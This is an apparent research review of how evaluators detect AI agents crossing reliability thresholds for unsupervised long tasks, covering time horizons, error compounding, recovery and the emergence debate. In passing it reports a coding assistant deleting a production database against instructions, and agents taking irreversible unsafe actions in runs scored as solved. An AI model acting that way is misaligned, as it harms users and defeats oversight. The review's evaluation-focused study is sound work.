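# Detecting Sudden Shifts in AI Capability: When Agents Can Finish Long Tasks Without Supervision

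## What a capability threshold is and how an average score can miss it

A capability threshold is a level of ability or reliability at which the way people can use an AI system, or the risk it poses, changes in kind. A spelling corrector that goes from 95% to 96% accuracy does the same job slightly better. A coding system that once needed a programmer beside it, and now needs one only to review the finished work, has become a different sort of tool, even if its test scores rose no more than the spelling corrector's. A crossing occurs when a system, or a line of successive systems, goes from below a stated threshold to above it. Companies deciding what to delegate and governments deciding when to intervene would like to know when a crossing has happened, but the usual test scores are poorly suited to detecting one.

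### Benchmarks, agents and supervision

Most public claims about AI progress rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, with a rule for marking the results. The main reported result is usually an aggregate score, which averages results over many tasks or even many benchmarks. Newer suites test agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, such as a command line or an email account, so they can take many steps towards a goal.

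The evaluation organisation METR reports results on over a hundred software tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it keeps up to date. Each agent attempts each task six times. METR also pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which lets it state a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a simulated workday in an ordinary job, with colleagues played by other AI models. The agent passes only if it satisfies every check attached to the task.

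*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, opens by stating that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance is unclear. This is partly because a benchmark typically leaves the agent alone until it stops, whereas people at work often step in while it is working.

A user can supervise an agent by approving each step in advance, checking the result afterwards, or rescuing a run that has got stuck. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of every action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying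 attention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the human. An approver is consulted only when the agent fails or reaches a risky action, and an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop.

A success rate can obscure how often people had to step in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers figures from January to August 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The tasks that needed intervention were successes but not unsupervised completions, which are tasks that an agent finishes to an acceptable standard with no human help or correction between the instruction and the result.

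### Three meanings of "threshold"

People use the word for three quite different situations.

The most dramatic kind of capability threshold is a jump in the underlying ability. A slightly larger or later model does something its predecessor could not do at all, and the jump appears whatever metric is used.

An ability that improves smoothly can also appear to jump when the measure is steep. Suppose a system fills in forms with ten fields, and a form counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the system gets each field right with probability *s*, independently of the others, it gets the whole form right with probability *s*¹⁰. Improving from 80% to 95% per field then raises the score from 11% to 60%. If the report shows only whether the score is above a pass mark, a steady climb appears as a single step. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*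 (2026) gives a formal version of this argument, in which a jump in a thresholded score is evidence about the metric and about where the system crossed the threshold, but does not establish a break in the ability itself. The steep measure is still appropriate for someone who needs the whole form right, and the same multiplication applies to an agent that must get every step of a long task right.

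The remaining meaning is the decision threshold, where a gradual gain passes the level at which people stop checking. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simple rule for it. Let *q* be the probability that an output is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review, and *r* the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the output unchecked costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore the cheaper course only while

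*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose an error takes 600 minutes to fix, a review takes 12 minutes, and reviewers leave an error in 1% of outputs. Skipping review then saves time on average once the system's accuracy exceeds 97%. A system that improves gradually from 96% to 98% has crossed that threshold, though a chart of its accuracy would show nothing unusual. If an error takes only 60 minutes to fix, the threshold is 79%, which the same system passed long ago. Whether a system has crossed the threshold therefore depends on the job as well as the model.

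People may not change their behaviour abruptly at such a point. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) allows for partial checking. In one worked example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. As the error rate falls, the best amount of checking shrinks gradually, with the logarithm of that rate, and reaches zero without a sudden drop when about 0.85% of drafts are defective.

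Lijo then tested it on AI reviewers, which could look up any of nine figures in a draft at a stated cost. Their checking changed far more abruptly than the theory prescribes. In 96% of reviews they looked up either nothing or everything, and the switch came between stated error rates of 2% and 5%, close to the 4.5% at which a full check breaks even. The test used only one model, with the costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people. Anthropic's data on approvals show a gradual drift with experience, but the curve for a whole population can be smooth even if each user changes habits suddenly.

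Safety policy also has decision thresholds. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) defines a capability threshold as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and makes a given threat more likely. It recommends justifying that link and ensuring that experts can agree from the results whether a model has crossed the threshold. Crossing such a threshold changes what a developer or regulator does, whereas the thresholds in the earlier cases affected what a user does.

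The three situations call for different evidence, and an average benchmark score provides almost none of it. To establish a jump in ability, an experimenter needs a finely graded measure, a series of models close together in size or date, and a jump that still appears when the scoring method changes. Rescoring the same runs with partial credit may be enough to show that the metric produced the jump. Identifying a decision threshold requires knowing the failure rate on the particular kind of work, how much harm an error does, how much work checking takes, and ideally what people did when the numbers changed.

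### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A has a 70% chance of succeeding on each task, while Model B always succeeds on 70 of them and always fails the other 30. Both average 70%, and a single run through the tasks would show about 70 successes and 30 failures for either model. The table also includes a later version of Model A that succeeds 85% of the time on every task.

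| | Model A | Model B | Model A, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Tasks passed in all of 3 attempts (expected) | 34 | 70 | 61 |
| Tasks passed in all of 10 attempts (expected) | 3 | 70 | 20 |
| Tasks passed at least once in 3 attempts (expected) | 97 | 70 | nearly 100 |
| Tasks that fail less than 1 time in 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Model A has no tasks that someone could delegate without supervision, while Model B has 70. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of average accuracy, which cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Evaluators can distinguish them by running each task k times and measuring how often the agent passes all k runs, written as pass^k.

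Model A can still be useful when a quick automatic test can tell a good result from a bad one. Its user can rerun each failed task until a result passes, and will complete nearly the whole suite. Rerunning Model B doesn't help, because it fails the same 30 tasks every time. Which model is better therefore depends on how much effort it takes to check results, which the average score doesn't measure.

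Model B's advantage also depends on the user knowing which tasks it does dependably, a condition that Gans (2026) works out in detail in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. A user who doesn't know where the gaps are and brings Model B a random task faces the same 30% risk as with Model A. Gans adds that an average can also mislead because of how it is weighted, and compares a system's knowledge to a bridge with spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the eight-metre spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Users can likewise meet a system's weak regions more often than a count of those regions would suggest.

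The improved Model A is the reverse case. Its average score has risen by 15 points, but it fails each task about one time in seven, so no task has become dependable and people still have to check its work.

Real agents fall between these extremes. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Barres and colleagues ran each of their tasks three times. Their best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, passed 68.2% of individual runs. It solved 84.0% of tasks at least once and 50.0% every time, so its results were mixed on 34.0%. If it had the same 68.2% chance on every task, like Model A, it would have solved about 97% at least once and 32% every time. Astra's failures therefore depend partly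 on the task, but also a good deal on chance. Passing all three runs doesn't show that Astra is reliable on a task, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% has about a 51% chance of passing three times in a row.

Training can also make a model worse at some tasks while its average score rises. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. In banking support, its average rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Of the 104 tasks, 69 improved, 28 got worse and 7 stayed the same; 46 of the changes were large enough to distinguish from noise. Across all five business areas, the share of tasks that the model could solve at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The model became more consistent at tasks it could already solve, so this is a milder case than the invented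 one. But a firm that relied on one of the tasks that truly got worse could not have learned of the decline from the average.

Broader aggregate scores hide more than narrower ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability. In CoworkerBench, it correlated at 0.87 with models' performance on most checks, but at only 0.30 with whether they kept confidential information private.

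### Missing a crossing, and announcing a false one

An evaluator can fail to notice that a system has crossed a threshold, or notice late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this for tests of dangerous abilities. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and take the highest level that any test has caught as the estimate of what the system can do. Tests in the model can miss a danger but cannot invent one, so the estimate is a lower bound. If the threshold is *y*\*, the system's true level is *y*ₜ, and *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*, the probability that the evaluator has detected the crossing is

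1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

When a system crosses the threshold, the integral is zero, so the chance of detection is also zero. That chance grows only as the system moves further past the threshold. One unit beyond it, the chance is 63% with a constant sensitivity of 1 and 95% with a sensitivity of 3. If nobody has built tests for the levels just above the threshold, the system can pass through all of them undetected.

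If a dangerous ability crosses a threshold and no one notices, safeguards arrive late or not at all. Missing a crossing in ordinary work wastes effort. In one of Lijo's comparisons, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 financial briefs from an AI drafter and found nothing to correct. The drafter and reviewer together cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model working alone, took 3.2 times as long, and produced no better result.

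Small samples can easily lead to false announcements. Suppose every task in a suite has a true reliability of 80%, and an evaluator labels a task "reliable" if at least nine of ten attempts succeed. Lijo calculates that 37.6% of the tasks will earn the label, and that those tasks will appear 93% reliable on average. An evaluator would need to audit 352 drafts and find no defects to certify with 95% confidence that a drafter's error rate is below the 0.85% in the earlier example.

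A system can pass a demonstration and still be too unreliable for regular use. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested 72 combinations of model, task and set-up on the kind of document work that financial firms do. In 57 of them, the system produced a fully correct run on a single case. Only 32 met one practitioner's standard for regular use, which included 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, and the same output from the same input wherever that could be compared. More than two fifths of the combinations that passed the demonstration fell short of that standard.

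A false announcement is harmful because people stop checking. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that a drafter erred in 3% of briefs, though the true rate was 30%, it skipped all checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When the reviewer was given the true rate, no wrong figures got through. Using the experiment's time values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of trouble later. Some errors can't be given a time value like this. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against instructions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms also have a growing incentive to deploy unverified work as automation gets cheaper and long tasks get harder to check.

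In Lijo's model of ordinary work, trusting a system ten times too much loses 33.5 minutes per task, and trusting it ten times too little loses about seven, provided its error rate is well above the point where checking stops being worth the time. That favours caution about declaring an agent ready to work alone. For a dangerous capability, it is probably safer to declare the threshold crossed too early than too late, because a false alarm delays a product while a missed crossing may leave the public exposed to harm. An evaluator who uses the same standard of proof for both decisions is likely to get one of them wrong.

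Evidence on actual threshold crossings comes from several sources. Theorists work out how small gains per step affect long tasks, and experimenters compare models of increasing scale to see whether abilities appear suddenly. Time-horizon tests measure performance on tasks of different lengths, and repeated runs of the same task measure consistency. Case reports and field data record what happened when people let agents work alone, usually with little control over the conditions. Developers and outside assessors have also made formal decisions about whether a particular model had crossed a particular threshold.

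## Theory: why small gains per step can make long tasks suddenly feasible

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent must get *n* steps right, and each has an independent probability *p* of success, the agent completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. On a 500-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate from about 0.7% to about 61%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

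Most of that change happens in a narrow band of accuracy per step. Success on the 500-step task rises from 10% to 90% as accuracy per step goes from 99.54% to 99.98%. But this means cutting errors about 22-fold, from one in about 220 steps to one in about 4,700, and the same rise in success on any other long task takes roughly the same reduction. How sudden the change is therefore depends on how fast developers cut the error rate. If errors halve every year, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about four and a half years, and if they halve every three months, it takes a little over one. This kind of threshold doesn't require a jump in the underlying ability, so it can exist whichever side is right in the dispute over "emergent" abilities.

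Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that an agent completes at a chosen success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 693 steps, and with 99.99%, one of 6,931 steps. Halving the error rate doubles this horizon. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.5%, and then to 99.75%, doubles its horizon twice, although the second gain is half as big in percentage points. Scores on short tasks can therefore flatten while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially.

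### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's software tasks, with length measured in the time a human needs. This avoids having to decide what counts as a step, because one 60-minute task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row. The assumption is a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of human work, given that none has happened yet, is the same throughout the task. Success then declines with length as a radioactive sample decays with time:

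*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀),

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, now also the agent's half-life. Solving for the length at which success equals *q* gives

*T*(*q*) = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*q*).

The 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours and 13 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of just under nine minutes. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

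For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, while the half-life model predicts 0.32, a gap Ord considered within the noise. Ord also judged by eye that exponential curves fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two, and called for a formal comparison. If METR's estimate of a seven-month doubling time held, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

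Human workers did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, well above the rate a constant hazard implies. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

In a January blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* sets the scale and *k* the shape. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. *k* was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and near 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but *k* showed no clear trend.

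This led Ord to withdraw the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put the typical *k* for agents at about 0.6. For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard predicts higher success rates than a constant one on tasks longer than the horizon and lower rates on shorter tasks. With *k* at 0.6, the agent with a ten-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. The choice of curve is far from settled, since Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for the other seven.

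The hazard measured across a suite of tasks can fall over time even if the agent's hazard on each task stays constant. Suppose the agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of the tasks, which are easy, and one hour on the rest, which are hard. Across the whole suite, it fails 28% of the time in the first hour but only 7% of the time in the eighth, given that it got that far. This happens because hard tasks cause most of the early failures, leaving mostly easy tasks among the runs that last longer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

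Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with *k* below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising hazard, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. No amount of data with one run per task can therefore show whether the hazard falls within tasks. Repeated runs help, because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs, and none of the main analyses clearly showed a hazard that falls within tasks. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data release, and for three of the five models that allowed the same strict comparison in the newer one.

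That reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic, where each result feeds into the next. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each in two versions, one with 24 steps and one with 48 that began with the same 24. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain than on the same steps alone. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A long task can therefore be harder from its first steps, which in METR's data would look the same as a rising hazard. The experiment covers two small models and one artificial task, so it shows that the assumption can fail but doesn't show that it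 fails for METR's tasks.

The dispute matters for how people organise long jobs. *on economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that splitting a plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts at the high initial failure rate. This follows only if the failure rate falls during each task. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting the work helped in that case, though someone would first have to verify the intermediate value.

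### When one error makes the next more likely

The formula *p*ⁿ also assumes that steps are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task so simple that only careful execution mattered. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word and the model had to add its number to a running total. The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and answered without writing out reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share of error-free runs would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

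To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost unaffected by length but still did worse after a history of errors. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

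The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Models that reason can still do worse on longer chains, as both models in Zhao's experiment did. But reasoning greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. When the required accuracy was 80%, GPT-5 could sum 2,176 numbers at once, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every addition within a run were equally reliable, GPT-5 would get each one right 99.99% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per addition would correspond to an 18-fold difference in length.

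Later work looks more closely at what goes wrong inside such steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same Qwen3 models and found that extra blocks of text in the context disrupted the models' running counter far more than their processing of the current item. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in a model's attention mechanism accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong output. Their two-parameter formula fitted the accuracy of three reasoning models on many arithmetic and repetitive tasks, with some deviations. In their model, accuracy can drop as tasks get longer even if no earlier answer was wrong.

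Errors also cluster when agents do realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap may again come from differences in task difficulty, because a hard task produces wrong steps close together even if none causes the next. Sinha and colleagues avoid that problem by using invented histories, so their results are better evidence that errors cause more errors, though their task is much less realistic.

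Removing old mistakes from the agent's history by showing the model only the most recent turns helped in the running-sum task. But real agents also leave mistakes in files and databases. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value and let other models take over. The new models got 66% of the remaining items right when given a truthful note about the error, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the correct value lowered the share they got right from 50% to 44%. The wrong value was still there, and the edited history gave the new models less reason to look for it.

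### What recovery adds

So far we have assumed that every error is fatal. Suppose instead that the agent makes an error with probability *e* per step, and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do harm. Its success rate over *n* steps is then (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

| Errors per step | Share caught | Success over 500 steps | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 0.7% | 69 |
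| 1% | 50% | 8% | 138 |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 1,386 |
| 0.1% | none | 61% | 693 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 98% | 13,863 |

Catching 95% of errors instead of 50% raises the success rate from about 8% to about 78%. An agent that errs in 1% of steps but catches nearly all its errors even outperforms one that errs in 0.1% of steps and catches none. A developer could therefore move an agent past a threshold by improving only its error recovery, and a test of isolated steps would not detect the change.

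Computer-use agents still do poorly on this measure. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that six models noticed their own mistakes without a hint in only 19.8% to 37.7% of cases, with average delays of 9 to 42 steps. Even if an agent repaired every mistake it noticed and the delay did no lasting harm, recovery at those rates would lengthen its horizon by a factor of only 1.25 to 1.6. Recovery also seems to be partly a separate skill from completing tasks. Further training on successful runs raised one model's success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on recovery made a model with a 24.5% success rate better at rescuing Kimi-K3's failed runs than Kimi-K3 itself, which had a 66.9% success rate.

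How well agents recover from mistakes probably depends on the feedback they get. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where a failing test or an error message often exposes the problem, and 19% in computer use. The two domains also differ in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. Similarly, though, most agents in *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, eventually recovered from explicit errors such as a rejected building site, but agents tended to overlook details when they got no error message.

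### Could the horizon grow without limit?

If an agent fails to catch a fixed share of its errors, however small, fatal errors keep occurring at a constant rate, and its chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer. A falling hazard prevents this only if the hazards over a task of unlimited length add up to a finite total. With a Weibull *k* of 0.6, the hazard falls too slowly for that, so the horizon is finite even on the optimistic reading of Hamilton's result.

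Checking and redoing work in short stretches could remove the limit. If the 500-step task is divided into 50 stretches of ten steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step gets each stretch right 90.4% of the time. With a perfect check, and redoing each stretch until it passes, the agent does about 553 steps on average instead of 500 and always ends with a correct result. Without checks, it succeeded 0.7% of the time. Longer tasks then take more work but are no less likely to succeed when the agent uses these checks.

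A realistic check misses some faults. If it misses one bad stretch in ten, the success rate is 59% on the 500-step task and about 0.5% on a 5,000-step task. Three such checks raise the rate on the 500-step task to 99.5%, if each has a one-in-ten chance of missing a fault regardless of what the others missed. A fourth check gives the 5,000-step task the same success rate. The number of checks needed per stretch grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so checking would remain practical for very long tasks. If all the checks miss the same faults, adding more doesn't help.

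*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) suggests why recovering from errors is hard in practice. The study used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Having several agents look at the same work therefore did not provide several independent checks. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often recovery works.

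Some errors also can't be undone. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that revising a plan does not reverse what an agent has already done to its environment. An audit by Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. Some of the unsafe actions occurred in runs that counted as solved. If each stretch of a task carries even a small fixed risk of an irreversible mistake that ruins the task, the horizon is finite again, however good the checks are. For an unlimited horizon, the agent would have to work on copies or backups, or have such actions checked before it takes them.

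### When it pays to stop checking

A longer horizon changes how people work only when it makes supervision unnecessary. The rule for skipping review of financial documents carries over to agents. If checks find every failure and repairs cost nothing, leaving an agent alone pays once its reliability on the task, *R*, exceeds a level set by the cost of a check, *c*, and the loss from an undetected failure, *L*:

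*R* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

If a check costs $50, the threshold is 95% for a loss of $1,000 and 99.5% for a loss of $10,000.

Combining this rule with the half-life gives the longest task a user should leave unchecked, which is about 1.44 × *T*₅₀ × *c*/*L* when *c* is much smaller than *L*. For an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon, the first user's limit is 44 minutes and the second user's is just over four minutes. To delegate the same work, the second user needs an agent with roughly ten times the horizon, which takes more than three further doublings. A single model release can therefore change what the first user delegates without making any difference to the second. The limits also depend heavily on the shape of the success curve. If success follows a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, the first user's limit falls from 44 minutes to about eight.

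Checking usually costs more for longer tasks, which can make the switch more abrupt. Suppose a check costs $10 per hour of human work in the task, a failure costs $1,000 whatever the task's length, and the hazard is constant. The risk of failure and the cost of checking then both grow with task length. Once the 50% horizon passes about 69 hours, checking stops being worthwhile for tasks of every length at the same time. In practice, the loss from a failure often grows with task length too, so each user again has a separate limit on length.

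Relaxing other simplifications can move the threshold in either direction. If repairing a fault found by the check costs $200, the 95% threshold drops to 93.75%, because part of the $1,000 loss is no longer avoidable. It drops further if the reviewer misses some faults. But a user who could not survive a rare disaster, such as the deletion of the only copy of a database, may want a check even above the threshold, because the rule is based on average loss.

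To apply the rule, a user also needs *R* for the task at hand, which may differ from the agent's average across tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time on nine tenths of the first user's tasks and 60% of the time on the rest. Its average is 95.9%, just above that user's threshold, so if the user knows only the average, they will check nothing and lose about $41 per task. If they can tell the two kinds of tasks apart, they will check only the unreliable tenth, at an average cost of about $6 per task.

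## Scaling experiments: do abilities appear suddenly?

Long tasks can become feasible within a short period even if an agent's accuracy per step improves smoothly. Whether an ability itself can also improve suddenly is a separate question, which researchers have argued about since 2022 under the name "emergent abilities". Most of their experiments compare language models of different sizes on short questions. The models are now old and the tasks are much simpler than an agent's, but the same arguments come up whenever someone reports a sudden change.

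### The original plots

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not. Extending the trend among the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. The team collected published results on eight tasks from five model families and plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. Scores stayed near random guessing across a wide range of computation, then rose well above it.

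On one task, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and about 2 × 10²² training operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

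A flat curve turned out to be poor evidence that an ability would never appear. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture. On 14 other tasks, a smaller PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on how developers train the model as well as on the task.

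Wei and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own plots, which is that counting only exact matches as correct can hide gradual gains. On six tasks where scores jumped, they found that the probability assigned to the right answer rose with model size even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

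### Jumps that depend on the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a general explanation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an answer counts only if every token is right, the chances of getting each token right multiply, as with the ten fields of a form. Steady improvement per token can therefore look like a sudden jump, especially when there are few models to compare. When the same models are scored by their average number of wrong tokens, they improve steadily.

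"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method caused the sudden rise in GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy. It rescored the same outputs with partial credit, based on how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. The sudden rise became a smooth improvement. The paper then returned to exact-match scoring but used many more questions. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right in 100 questions, so a small test will usually show zero. With the larger samples, every GPT-3 model scored above chance. But the paper tested only four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so no metric could have revealed a sharp change between those two sizes.

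"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. Only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics had produced any of the jumps that an earlier researcher had identified by hand. Over 92% of those jumps came from two metrics: exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the model's most probable option is the right one. That share would be weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most of the tests used those two metrics anyway. The paper also made a more direct check by rescoring tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which squares the gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

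Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. In small networks that compress and rebuild photographs, error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the score counted only images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved steadily on single images, but appeared to jump when a sequence counted only if they classified every image in it correctly.

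These experiments show that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way, as the paper acknowledges. It also warns that with 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families, there are 88,000 curves to search, and a few will look abrupt by chance.

### Bends that survive a change of metric

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same body of text. They compared the models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text, instead of by size. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school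 maths problems in English and Chinese), scores were no better than random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the Brier score and with the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the bend remained under both. They did not rescore the maths problems, so exact-match scoring may account for part of the bend there. The loss value of 2.2 does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens. The evidence for the bend comes from intermediate versions of three models, since the 28 smaller ones never got past it.

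Their analysis also shows a weakness in the Brier score. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, where lower is better. A model that gives 100% to an option picked at random averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning anything about the answers. In Du's data the score improved before the bend, but it was no better than an even guess would get. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's rescored results could have the same cause.

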